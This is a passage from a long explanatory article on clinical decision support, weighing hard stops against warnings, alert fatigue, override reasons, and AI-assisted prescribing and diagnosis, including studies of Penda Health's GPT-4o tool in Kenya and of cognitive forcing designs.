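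Worse, every abandoned order counted as a success, even if the patient needed the drug. The researchers therefore checked each month for delayed treatment and found four cases among patients whose orders had been blocked. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. The other two waited one day and three days for warfarin.

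The university's ethics board had been so confident in the block that it questioned whether withholding the block from the control group was ethical. The board ended the trial about a month early because of these four patients. The researchers found no infection or clot in their records that the delays could have caused. But the blocks involved only 52 patients, so about 1 in 13 went without a needed drug for a day or more. The researchers did not count the bleeds the block prevented, and Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

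The trial does not show whether a block is better than a warning, because the control group got phone calls rather than an on-screen warning. Blocks may also become less effective over time. The share of desired responses was highest in the first three months and then fell steadily, although it was still above the control group's at the end.

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing and that most of those that measured patient outcomes also reported a benefit. Besides the Philadelphia trial, it describes a study in which surgical infections rose after an alert was introduced to shorten preventive antibiotic courses in heart surgery. A hospital that measured only prescribing would have concluded that both alerts were working well.

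### What one more warning costs

Adding a soft stop does more harm through alert fatigue than through the few seconds it takes to dismiss. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) estimated this fatigue among 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Between 2010 and mid-2013, the clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a flu vaccine, and 326,000 drug alerts.

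The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders. The likelihood of accepting a given reminder was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

If the 30% figure is causal, adding reminders soon becomes self-defeating. The table starts from three reminders per visit and a 20% acceptance rate.

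| Reminders per visit | Share accepted | Accepted per 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 60 |
| 4 | 14% | 56 |
| 5 | 9.8% | 49 |

When clinicians get a fourth reminder, they act on less of the advice they see. The median clinician in the study was already getting 3.2 reminders per visit. A hospital with that many reminders could probably increase vaccinations more by deleting a useless one than by adding a good one.

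The 30% figure may be too high, because the study was observational and compared different clinicians. Clinicians who received more drug alerts accepted reminders more often, the opposite of what alert fatigue would cause. Ancker and colleagues suspect that this reflects unmeasured differences between patients, such as how many drugs they took. Similar differences could account for part of the 30%. Ancker and colleagues also cite earlier research that found no link between the number of alerts and the override rate.

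Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts. After overriding an alert once, they overrode its repeats for the same patient 99.9% of the time. Where clinicians respond to alerts this way, another warning is unlikely to prevent a dangerous order, but a block might.

It is less clear whether a single warning loses its effect over time. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders, and only the flu vaccine reminder showed an early peak and decline, probably because patients were getting vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. The New York identity box with the 2.5-second delay also kept most of its effect for two years. But responses to the Philadelphia block declined within months. In another study that Ancker cites, the response rate for a clinical trial recruitment alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

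In a more recent qualitative study, *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they had opened a chart for another reason. Some also reported less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them. Low reported fatigue in a survey could therefore mean either that the alerts are good or that clinicians don't read them.

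### Penda's graded warnings

AI can comment on almost anything in a patient's notes, so it could produce far more warnings than fixed rules do. AI Consult, the tool used at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, limits interruptions by grading its output. Each time a clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which returns one of three colours.

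| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A checkmark |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell, which the clinician can open or ignore |
| Red | Safety-critical concerns | A pop-up, which the clinician must view and acknowledge |

Even a red alert is a soft stop, since the clinician can acknowledge the pop-up and change nothing. Penda added the green checkmark because clinicians were waiting to see whether a warning would appear. An earlier version gave advice only when a clinician asked for it, and clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits.

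*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* compares 39,849 visits in early 2025, after Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. Independent physicians rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 6.9 to 24.2) and 13% fewer treatment errors (6.8 to 18.3). That is one fewer treatment error for about every 14 visits.

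These results are promising, but OpenAI funded the study and its staff helped write it. The raters judged care only from the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, which may have made their care look better than it was. Two physicians who rated the same visit also often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

A warning may do little by itself. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved, both for clinicians who could see the warnings and for those who could not, for whom the software ran silently. In the first month the share was 35 to 40% in both groups, so seeing the warnings hardly increased the number of problems clinicians resolved. Penda then made the software faster, appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote it, coached clinicians individually, and showed them how they ranked against their peers. The share fell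 to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, which could easily be chance, and 12.7% afterwards.

Because Penda changed several things at once, the study cannot separate the effect of coaching from that of fixing the software. In the first month, red alerts were not reliably visible. That month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another look at the child's breathing. Penda could not determine whether the clinician saw them.

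Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues have since tested the tool in a separate randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). The trial assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of 4,654 in the control group. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to higher-level care, and events such as a missed diagnosis or death. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI provided computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis.

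After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 0.55 to 1.08). The raw figures favored the control group, probably because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group and 8.6% of the control group. The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of failures but not a modest improvement. Its results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

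Independent experts again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes as better. The most likely explanation for the weak effect on patients is that most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway. The researchers also added no incentives or enforcement, so the warnings lacked the extra support that Penda had given them earlier. Some control clinicians may already have learned from the tool, since the earlier study ended in the same network only four days before the trial began.

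The tool's effect on visit length is also uncertain. In the 2025 study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, or about 48 extra minutes of clinician time per treatment error avoided, although the tool also prevented other errors in that time. In the trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

### When a block does more good than a warning

The choice between blocking and warning comes down to four quantities:

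- *p* is the share of flagged orders that are really wrong.
- *H* is the average harm when a wrong order goes through.
- *D* is the average harm when a block delays a right order.
- *e* is the extra share of wrong orders that a block stops, compared with a warning.

A block does more good than a warning when the extra harm it prevents, *e* × *p* × *H*, is larger than the harm it causes, (1 − *p*) × *D*. The next table uses invented values to show how accurate a rule must be to justify blocking.

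| Extra share of wrong orders stopped (*e*) | Minimum *p* if a delay is as harmful as an error | Minimum *p* if a delay is a tenth as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 17% |
| 10% | 91% | 50% |

The usual conditions for a hard stop follow from this. The rule should rarely be wrong, which raises *p*. The error should be severe, which raises *H*. A safe alternative and a fast release route both lower *D*. If clinicians already heed nearly every warning, *e* is small and a block adds little.

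The formula leaves out the time of the people who release orders and the chance that clinicians will find a way around the block. Both omissions make blocking look better than it is, especially in a hospital with many rules. A hospital should therefore normally block orders only with a rule that is almost never wrong, even where the table allows one that is wrong 50% of the time.

A release route can also be too fast. If the doctor can release the order in two seconds, wrong orders get through as easily as right ones, and *e* falls towards zero. The person who releases it should be quick to reach but should look at the chart first.

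The Philadelphia block did badly on *D*. An untreated clot or infection can be as dangerous as a bleed, and the message offered no substitute for the antibiotic. It also gave instructions for urgent antibiotic orders but not for urgent warfarin orders, which may have contributed to the two warfarin delays.

A block on the enoxaparin order would do much better. An overdose can cause serious bleeding, and the alternative is the same drug given once a day instead of twice. Both schedules begin with the same 80 mg injection, so the patient can have her first dose immediately. If the block is wrong, perhaps because this morning's blood sample was faulty, the pharmacist has twelve hours to release the original order before she misses a dose. A block that left her with no enoxaparin order at all would lose this advantage.

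### Should AI output trigger a block?

The Kenyan results offer some support for letting AI block orders. Agweyu's expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed only 19.5%, partly followed 57.3% and ignored 23.2%. Because so much good advice went unused, *e* could be large.

A warning can give sound advice, however, even when the clinician's plan was not dangerous. In the 2025 study, raters found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red warning about treatment, but also in 34% of those that ended green. For diagnosis, the figures were 46% and 21%. For tests they were 29% and 31%, so a red warning about tests did not help identify clinicians' errors. Some of these percentages would probably change with a newer model than GPT-4o, but a hospital would still need to check each type of warning separately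 before turning it into a block.

The number of blocks would be a problem even with a more accurate model. Penda handles more than 1,000 visits a day, and at the end of the 2025 study about 35% of visits with the tool triggered a red warning on the first check. If red warnings were hard stops, at least 350 patients a day would wait for a correction or a release. The expert panel rated 4.2% of red alerts as somewhat unsafe or worse, so clinicians would be under pressure to follow bad advice for about 15 of those patients. Clinicians in settings like these often have no senior colleague to consult, so it is unclear who would release the orders.

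Most of the problems also seem too mild to justify a block. A third of visits drew a red warning, while treatment failed in about 2% of the trial's patients. Some red warnings concern emergencies, such as the infant with low oxygen, but a hospital could write a fixed rule that blocks orders only when oxygen is dangerously low.

Staff can also read a fixed rule, test it in advance and know what will satisfy it. In Penda's survey, one clinician complained that the tool kept changing its recommended approach. Another said that it gave red warnings for injections even after the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep tablets down. If those warnings had blocked the orders, the clinician might have found it quickest to reword the notes until the red warning cleared, which would make the record less accurate without improving the treatment.

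An AI output can be useful as a warning even if it is often wrong. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinician in Nairobi credits AI Consult with helping her find an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. Listening to a baby's heart takes a minute, so a prompt to do it may be worthwhile even if nearly all the babies are healthy. But blocking the visit until a specialist had listened would be unreasonable.

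Hospitals can also block the AI system and only warn the doctor. If the tool proposes 80 mg twice a day for a patient whose clearance is below 30, the software can stop the proposal from becoming a draft order and show the doctor why. The doctor can still type the order by hand. A wrong block then takes only a few seconds of typing to get around, which makes *D* very small, so even an uncertain signal, such as disagreement between two models, could be enough to trigger a block.

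## Does asking for a reason improve overrides?

A system can leave the final decision to the doctor and still ask for a reason when the doctor overrides it. Being asked may make the doctor reconsider, and the reason given may explain an odd-looking order to colleagues or show the people who maintain the system that its advice was wrong. In a large trial, having to write a reason reduced unjustified antibiotic prescribing, and at one group of hospitals, irritated comments exposed dozens of faulty alerts. Reasons picked from a list have worked much less well, and colleagues often can't see them. With AI, asking for a reason may also push doctors to agree with the system when it is wrong.

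### Making the clinician reconsider

The best evidence comes from a trial on prescribing antibiotics for colds and other respiratory infections that antibiotics do not help. Its protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, is based on the idea that many doctors already know the guidelines, so more teaching would achieve little and social pressure might work better.

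In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) tested three interventions on 248 clinicians in Boston and Los Angeles. The first was a prompt that required clinicians to type a justification when they ordered an antibiotic for a diagnosis that did not call for it. The justification went into the patient's chart unless the clinician cancelled the prescription. The second was a pop-up that suggested other treatments. The third was a monthly email telling clinicians whether they were a "top performer" compared with their peers. The researchers randomised whole practices, and some practices received more than one intervention.

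| Intervention | Prescribing rate at the start | Rate at month 18 | Fall beyond that in control practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points (not significant) |

The 95% confidence interval for the reduction from the written justification prompt is 2.9 to 9.1 percentage points. If the practices using the prompt had followed the control trend, their rate of unjustified prescribing would have ended at about 12%, so the prompt seems to have prevented more than half of the unjustified prescriptions that would otherwise have remained.

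The control practices improved by 11 points without any prompt, perhaps because the clinicians had taken a short course on the guidelines and knew that researchers were watching. A hospital that compared only its own figures from before and after the prompt would have credited it with 18 points instead of 7. The USC Schaeffer Center's *Without a 'Nudge;' Old Prescribing Habits Die Hard*, a news item from the research group's own university, makes this mistake by giving 18 points as the reduction compared with the control group.

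An earlier pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, found no significant effect from any of its three interventions. The prescribing rate for the same kind of diagnosis fell from 24.7% to 5.2% over the whole trial, which left few prescriptions for a prompt to prevent. A later review, *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, gives the pilot's odds ratio as 0.98, with an interval from 0.42 to 2.29, which is wide enough to include both a large benefit and a large harm.

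The effect of the written justification faded after the prompt was removed. In a 2017 follow-up led by Jeffrey Linder, the prescribing rate in the justification practices rose from 6% to 10% in the year after the trial, while the control rate fell from 14% to 12%, so the gap shrank from 8 points to 2. In the practices that had received peer-comparison emails, the rate rose only from 5% to 6%. According to the USC Schaeffer Center, the researchers suggested that the emails had a more lasting effect because they did not depend on prompts in the record, and that careful prescribing may have become part of how the doctors saw themselves. A hospital that wants the benefit of written justifications should therefore expect to keep the prompt in place.

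Concern for reputation probably explains much of the effect. *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians* describes a later opioid trial with a similar prompt and traces the method to research showing that people follow norms partly because they care what others think of them. Clinicians in that trial knew that their justification would be visible in the record. They would not feel the same pressure if their reasons were stored in a database where no one would see them.

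The antibiotic result is hard to carry over to AI for two reasons. First, the prompt appeared rarely. The trial recorded 16,959 relevant visits in 18 months, or about four a month for each clinician. At the prescribing rates above, a clinician in the justification group would have seen the prompt roughly once every month or two. An AI tool that drafts orders all day could ask for reasons many times a shift, and clinicians are unlikely to write careful ones that often. Second, the guideline was right and the doctors mostly knew it, so having to justify an antibiotic for a cold made them face the weakness of their case. An AI recommendation will sometimes be wrong, and asking for a reason then puts the same pressure on a doctor who has good grounds to override it.

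### What clinicians put in the box

Most override reasons are quicker to give than those in the antibiotic trial because the clinician picks from a list that usually includes one that fits.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts in primary care practices linked to two Boston hospitals. The hospitals had already removed many unimportant alerts, and those in the study warned of interactions likely to cause serious injury. Reviewers judged 158 of the overrides (31.9%) inappropriate, though the paper's text gives the share as "over one third". The sample came from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, so it probably makes the average clinician look worse than they are.

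The most common reason was "will monitor as recommended", which clinicians chose for 43.9% of the overrides. The researchers checked the charts for 121 appropriate overrides with this reason and found the recommended tests in only 43 (35.5%). Clinicians who said they would adjust the dose followed through somewhat more often, in 21 of 35 cases. The claim that the patient had already tolerated the combination was usually plausible, since in 63 of 78 cases enough time had passed for the newer drug to build up in the body.

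Suppose the doctor treating the woman with the clot in her lung overrides the kidney warning and picks "will monitor". She gets twice her daily dose and, on these figures, will probably not get the test that might reveal the problem, though her record will look as if somebody had dealt with the risk.

Clinicians typed an explanation for only 18 of the 496 overrides (3.6%). For another 80, they chose "other" and left the text field blank. Results at other hospitals are similar. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, "will monitor" was again the most common reason, at 33.0%, and clinicians typed something for only 0.6% of alerts.

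Records from two Saudi hospitals are even worse. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers more than four million overrides. Users gave no reason for 37.7% of them and chose "physician approved override" for 43.3%, which doesn't explain why the alert was overridden. They typed text for fewer than 0.5%, and 68% of that text was nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". A hospital could correctly report from these records that it had documented a reason for more than 60% of its overrides, but the figure would be nearly useless.

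Clinicians also often respond by postponing the alert. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied an alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure at 15 primary care clinics. It recommended starting or increasing a blood pressure drug, with the order already selected. The paper calls it a hard stop, but clinicians could get past it by deferring it or choosing a reason.

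| Response to 1,243 alerts | Number |
|---|---|
| Overridden: will repeat the blood pressure measurement | 283 |
| Overridden: will review chart | 188 |
| Overridden: will discuss with patient | 179 |
| Overridden: other reason | 81 |
| Overridden: will order different dose | 11 |
| Deferred: remind me next visit | 182 |

Clinicians overrode 742 alerts (59.6%), and for 650 of these they gave as the reason something they planned to do later. These reasons were not necessarily evasive, because the alert appeared when the clinician opened the chart, often before they had spoken to the patient. One clinician wrote, "Never met him yet. This field is too early". It is also good medicine to measure blood pressure again before changing a drug.

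Many clinicians seem to have come back to the problem afterwards. In the randomised trial of this alert, patients whose clinicians saw it received a matching drug, test or referral more often than those under usual care (49.9% against 34.6%), and their blood pressure fell significantly more. A hospital therefore can't tell from a recorded override whether the clinician rejected the advice, or from "will monitor" whether anyone monitored the patient. It has to check the later orders.

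### Telling colleagues why

An override reason could save a colleague time. If the doctor keeps the twice-daily dose because this morning's blood sample was faulty, a note saying so would spare the pharmacist a phone call and give them a claim to check, provided the note reaches them.

Asking for a reason often doesn't improve overrides. In *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) collected override reasons from ten US sites. Some passed responsibility to another person, but other users often could not see the reasons. A doctor who picks such a reason may believe that a colleague has been told. The typed comments in Saudi Arabia included "allowed by doctor", so the person at the keyboard may often have been carrying out someone else's decision.

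The chart often explains an override better than the alert's reason field does. For 70 of the 80 Boston overrides marked "other" with no text, Slight's team found a possible reason in the notes. Typing the reason into the alert as well would have helped a colleague who saw only the order, but not one who read the notes.

Colleagues may also have little to say about most overrides. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that reviewing pharmacists made a recommendation for only 3.2% of very severe interaction alerts, and takes this as a sign that most overrides were justified. That may be right, but the pharmacists overrode more than 90% of the alerts of two common types and may have had alert fatigue too. Either way, sending every reason to a pharmacist would make the few that matter easy to miss. It makes more sense to show the reason beside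 the order and notify someone only when the reason requires them to act.

### Complaints as fault reports

Clinicians who type comments when they override alerts are often annoyed, and their annoyance has turned out to be useful. A student reviewing overrides at a Boston health system noticed that some comments were unusually angry. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) followed this up in *Cranky comments* by searching for faults in every alert rule with at least ten comments.

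Of the 120 rules the researchers examined, 62 were broken, meaning that they fired when their own logic should have prevented it. Another 13 did not account for something important in the chart. These 75 rules made up 26.6% of all the rules that fired in the period. The true share could be higher, because the researchers did not examine the 162 rules with fewer comments.

One rule was meant to warn about low or missing potassium results in patients taking digoxin, a heart drug. When a blood sample was damaged, the laboratory entered a word instead of a number, and the rule triggered an alert even if the patient had a recent normal result. After the hospital corrected the rule, its alerts fell from 977 a week to 474. Comments on another rule included "NOT ON CYCLOSPORINE" followed by a long row of exclamation marks. That rule called for blood tests for patients on cyclosporine, which suppresses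 the immune system, but did not exclude people who used it only as eye drops.

The researchers also tried to rank the rules automatically, so that a small team could start with those most likely to be faulty. Since most of the 120 rules were faulty, picking 20 at random would have found 12 or 13 faulty ones. The 20 rules with the highest rate of comments included only 8. A list of words and punctuation that suggest irritation found 16, and a simple machine-learning classifier found 17. The tone of comments seems to identify faulty rules better than their rate does, perhaps because clinicians also write politely to explain why a valid alert does not apply.

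The hospitals eventually decided to read every override comment. The 120 alert rules had drawn 36,369 comments in about 22 months, or about 55 a day. The comments averaged 25 characters, so a day's worth would fit on one page. The team that maintains the alerts now gets the comments in a daily email with the cranky ones highlighted.

Finding errors in the system is the easiest use of override reasons to adopt for AI, although it would need some changes. A fixed rule makes the same mistake every time, so maintainers can trace ten complaints to one line of logic. A language model's mistakes vary with the notes it reads, so maintainers would need a copy of the input, the output and the model version with each comment. Complaints, like cancelled orders, reveal only the errors that clinicians notice, so a lack of complaints is not evidence that the AI is right.

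### When only disagreement needs a reason

Reason boxes usually appear only when the clinician disagrees, so accepting the advice takes a click, but rejecting it also requires an explanation. If an AI tool works this way, it adds work for doctors who spot a mistake without slowing down those who miss it, which could make automation bias worse.

The antibiotic trial gives this worry some indirect support. When the researchers asked for a written reason for one choice, clinicians chose the other more often. The same effect could push clinicians towards the easier choice even when it is wrong.

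Whether a more demanding box helps patients then depends on which overrides it discourages. Reviewers judged about 68% of the Boston overrides appropriate. If such a box had discouraged overrides at random, it would have prevented about 68 appropriate ones for every 32 inappropriate ones. Patients would have been worse off if preventing an appropriate override did as much harm as allowing an inappropriate one. The antibiotic prompt avoided this problem because it appeared only for diagnoses where nearly every prescription was unjustified.

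One argument for requiring a reason is that it discourages unjustified overrides more than justified ones, because a doctor with a good reason can write it down in seconds, while a doctor without one has to invent it. This is plausible when doctors type their reasons, but not when they choose from a list, since "will monitor" is equally easy to pick with or without a plan. Requiring typed reasons also creates a bias against good grounds for doubt that are hard to put into words. An experienced doctor may distrust an AI diagnosis because the patient looks much sicker than their measurements indicate. If the AI supports its diagnosis with a tidy paragraph, "looks unwell" may seem a feeble response, even when it is the better evidence.

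Samal's kidney alert let clinicians avoid giving a reason by choosing "remind me next visit", which Samal and colleagues suggest some may have used as a workaround. But clinicians deferred only 182 alerts this way and gave a reason for 742, so picking from a short list cannot have deterred them much. The alert's orders were already ticked, which made them easy to accept, and in four cases the clinician appears to have signed for a drug by accident. One patient discovered the mistake after reading the visit summary and asked about the losartan, which they had never taken.

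Neither Meeker's trial nor Samal's compared asking for a reason only for overrides with asking for one for acceptances too, and neither deliberately gave clinicians wrong advice. The size of the effect with clinical AI is therefore uncertain. A trial could measure it by planting errors in AI recommendations and randomly varying which response needs an explanation. Until a hospital has such evidence about its own tool, it should interpret a falling override rate carefully, because the rate will fall if the AI improves or if doctors get tired of explaining themselves. The hospital can distinguish these causes only by reviewing the recommendations doctors accepted.

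### Responsibility for the decision

Fear of blame may also make doctors more likely to accept the tool's advice. If a doctor overrides good advice and the outcome is bad, the record contains their signed explanation, whereas accepting bad advice leaves only a click, and the doctor can point out that the hospital supplied the tool. But a specific reason may protect the doctor by showing that they considered the advice and had grounds to reject it. The worst entry is probably "will monitor" with no test after it, because it shows that the doctor knew about the risk and did not do what they said they would.

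In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026), Liu and Wu tested whether telling doctors who was responsible changed their diagnoses. They note that existing arrangements often place most of the liability on the individual clinician. Ninety-six Chinese physicians, in four groups of 24, worked through ten written cases adapted from the national licensing examination. For each case, the physicians gave a diagnosis, saw one from GPT-5.2 with its rationale, and could then revise their own if the two differed.

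| What doctors read about responsibility | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 59.2% |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Physician and AI developers share responsibility equally | 49.6% |
| Responsibility cues appear when doctor and AI disagree | 71.7% |

Telling doctors they were fully responsible made almost no difference, although the interval runs from about 9 points worse to 10 points better. Dratsch's advice that radiologists should feel accountable for their own decisions may be sound, but a statement at the start of the session does not seem enough to create that feeling. Sharing responsibility equally may have made the diagnoses worse, but the difference could be chance (*P* = 0.07). This group's confidence also matched its accuracy much less closely than the control group's did.

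Cues at the moment of disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Liu and Wu suggest that the cues prompted doctors to check more carefully. The cues may instead have made doctors defer to a model that was usually right. Doctors in this group did revise their answers more often than the controls, but the paper does not report how often GPT-5.2 was right. Doctors in the equal-responsibility group also revised their answers more often than the controls, yet their accuracy was the lowest of all, so deference alone does not explain the pattern very well. With 24 doctors in each group, some of the pattern may also be noise.

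The experiment involved no patients or lawsuits, and the doctors did not have to write a reason, but its design suggests a way around the asymmetry. The cue appeared whenever the doctor's diagnosis differed from the AI's, so it reached doctors who then adopted the AI's answer as well as those who kept their own. A reason box could work the same way, asking why the doctor chose the final diagnosis instead of why they rejected the AI's. The system would need a record of what the doctor thought before seeing the AI's answer. Liu and Wu also warn that alert fatigue could weaken the cues over time.

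### Choosing what to ask, and when

| Design | What it is good for | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Short coded list | Quick answers that a hospital can count | "Will monitor" fits almost any override |
| Optional text | Finding faulty advice | Most clinicians write nothing |
| Required text, visible in the chart | Making clinicians reconsider | Invites filler if it appears often |
| Reason for accepting high-risk advice | Reaching errors that the doctor has not noticed | Doctors can copy the AI's rationale |
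| Reasons from a random sample | Learning why clinicians accept or override, at low cost | Leaves most decisions unchanged |

Lists of override reasons are usually longer than they need to be. The ten sites in Wright's study had between 3 and 100 coded reasons each and 177 different ones in all, some of which had nothing to do with drug interactions. Three categories covered 78% of the overrides: the clinician would monitor or take precautions, the interaction was not clinically significant, or the benefit outweighed the risk. A list of four or five reasons should be enough for most alerts. One of them should be that the alert's advice is wrong, and reports of this should go straight to the people who can fix it.

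A doctor's promise to monitor a patient should also lead to action. The Boston system let doctors order a follow-up test from the alert, but most of those who said they would monitor still did not. A stronger version would add the test to the draft order when the doctor picks "will monitor", so the doctor has to sign or remove it. The accidental losartan prescription is a reason to limit this to tests, since an unwanted blood test does less harm than an unwanted drug.

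Requiring doctors to give a reason for every AI proposal they accept takes a lot of time. A doctor who accepts 40 proposals a day and takes ten seconds to explain each would spend nearly seven minutes on explanations, mostly for proposals that were fine. Explaining only the two riskiest would take 20 seconds. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*, a trial protocol, limits requests for justification in a similar way for opioids. A machine-learning model first identifies patients at elevated risk of overdose. The system then prompts for a justification only if the clinician starts a new opioid, exceeds a set dose, or combines an opioid with a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative.

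When a hospital does ask about acceptance, a factual question will probably work better than a request for an opinion. Doctors asked "Why do you agree?" may paste in the AI's rationale. If the question is "What is today's creatinine clearance?", a doctor about to accept 80 mg twice a day has to check the laboratory results, and will find that it is 27. The answer box should not appear beside the AI's figure of 53, because busy doctors will copy it, as doctors in the Bronx copied the patient's initials from the header.

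Sampling suits a hospital that mainly wants to know how clinicians are using the tool. If doctors respond to 10,000 AI proposals in a month, asking about a random 4% gives 400 answers. That is enough to estimate how often doctors have a particular reason to within about five percentage points, provided most of them answer honestly. The sample has to include acceptances, because unnoticed errors are among them. Sampling could easily miss a rare fault like the one with the eye drops, so the hospital should also keep an optional comment field on every recommendation and have someone read the comments each morning.

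## Does deciding before seeing the AI output protect judgement?

A doctor who explains a decision after reading the AI's advice has already been influenced by it. The AI-second workflow is meant to avoid this by hiding the advice until the doctor has recorded an answer. The evidence for this approach is mixed. In an experiment with laypeople, participants followed wrong advice less often when steps in the process made them think first. In two randomised experiments with clinicians, deciding first brought no overall advantage, and on some measures the clinicians who saw the AI's answer first did better.

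### What a first answer can do

People who see a number before making their own estimate tend to end up close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A doctor who first sees the AI's proposal of 80 mg of enoxaparin every twelve hours will probably look for reasons why that dose makes sense. If the doctor has to enter a dose before seeing the proposal, they must go to the chart, and can then use the AI's dose as a second piece of evidence. If the two doses differ, at least one is wrong, and the doctor has a reason to look again.

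Deciding before seeing the AI's dose helps the woman with the clot in her lung only if her doctor has seen this morning's kidney result. A doctor who remembers only the older clearance of 53 will enter the same wrong dose as the AI, and the match will be falsely reassuring. Deciding first mainly catches errors the doctor would not have made alone.

The doctor also has to settle the disagreement correctly. Suppose a doctor who is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question disagrees with an AI system, and the two make their mistakes independently. Exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the doctor depends on how accurate the AI is.

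| Accuracy of the AI | Chance that the doctor is right when they disagree |
|---|---|
| 96% | 14% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 60% | 73% |
| 50% | 80% |

Doctors should nearly always defer to the best of these systems when they disagree with it, so a workflow that made them stick to their first answers would do harm there. They should usually keep their own answer when they disagree with either of the two worst. A doctor who has recorded a first answer can see that it differs from the system's, but not which row of the table applies.

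### The experiment with meals

The study that made cognitive forcing popular among AI researchers used a task about food, not medicine. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) analysed results from 199 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, choosing each from a list of about ten.

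A simulated AI system recognised the main source of carbohydrate in 75% of the meals. When it failed, it suggested replacing the wrong ingredient. Some participants had no AI, and others saw its suggestions and explanations immediately, in some cases with a note of how confident it was. The rest used one of three cognitive forcing designs:

- They made a decision, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
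- They waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

Each participant tried two of the designs, with 12 scored meals in each. The AI was wrong about three of the 12. The table shows the results for the first choice, which was to find the main source of carbohydrate.

| | No AI | AI shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
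|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing cut overreliance by a quarter and more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI did far better on the meals the AI got wrong. For the complete decision, including the replacement, participants again gave more correct answers with cognitive forcing when the AI was wrong (9% against 3%), but the fall in overreliance was small and not statistically significant.

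The top row shows almost no gain across all meals, even though people caught many more of the AI's mistakes, so they must have done worse when the AI was right. If the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, accuracy on the rest would have fallen from about 72% to 67%. Thinking first apparently made people reject more of the AI's advice, both good and bad. On these numbers, it would make no difference to overall accuracy with an AI that was right about 80% of the time, and would reduce accuracy with a better one. This estimate is rough and treats all errors as equally serious, which they are not in medicine.

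Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs. Their experiment therefore supports making people think, but gives little evidence on whether deciding first is better than waiting half a minute or having to ask for the AI output. Only a share of the participants used each design, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ones that showed the AI's suggestion immediately (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted the forcing designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, though these differences were not significant. Across all the designs, when the AI was wrong, people did best with the systems they liked and trusted least. A hospital that chooses a workflow by asking clinicians which they prefer may therefore pick the one that leaves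 them most exposed to the AI's errors.

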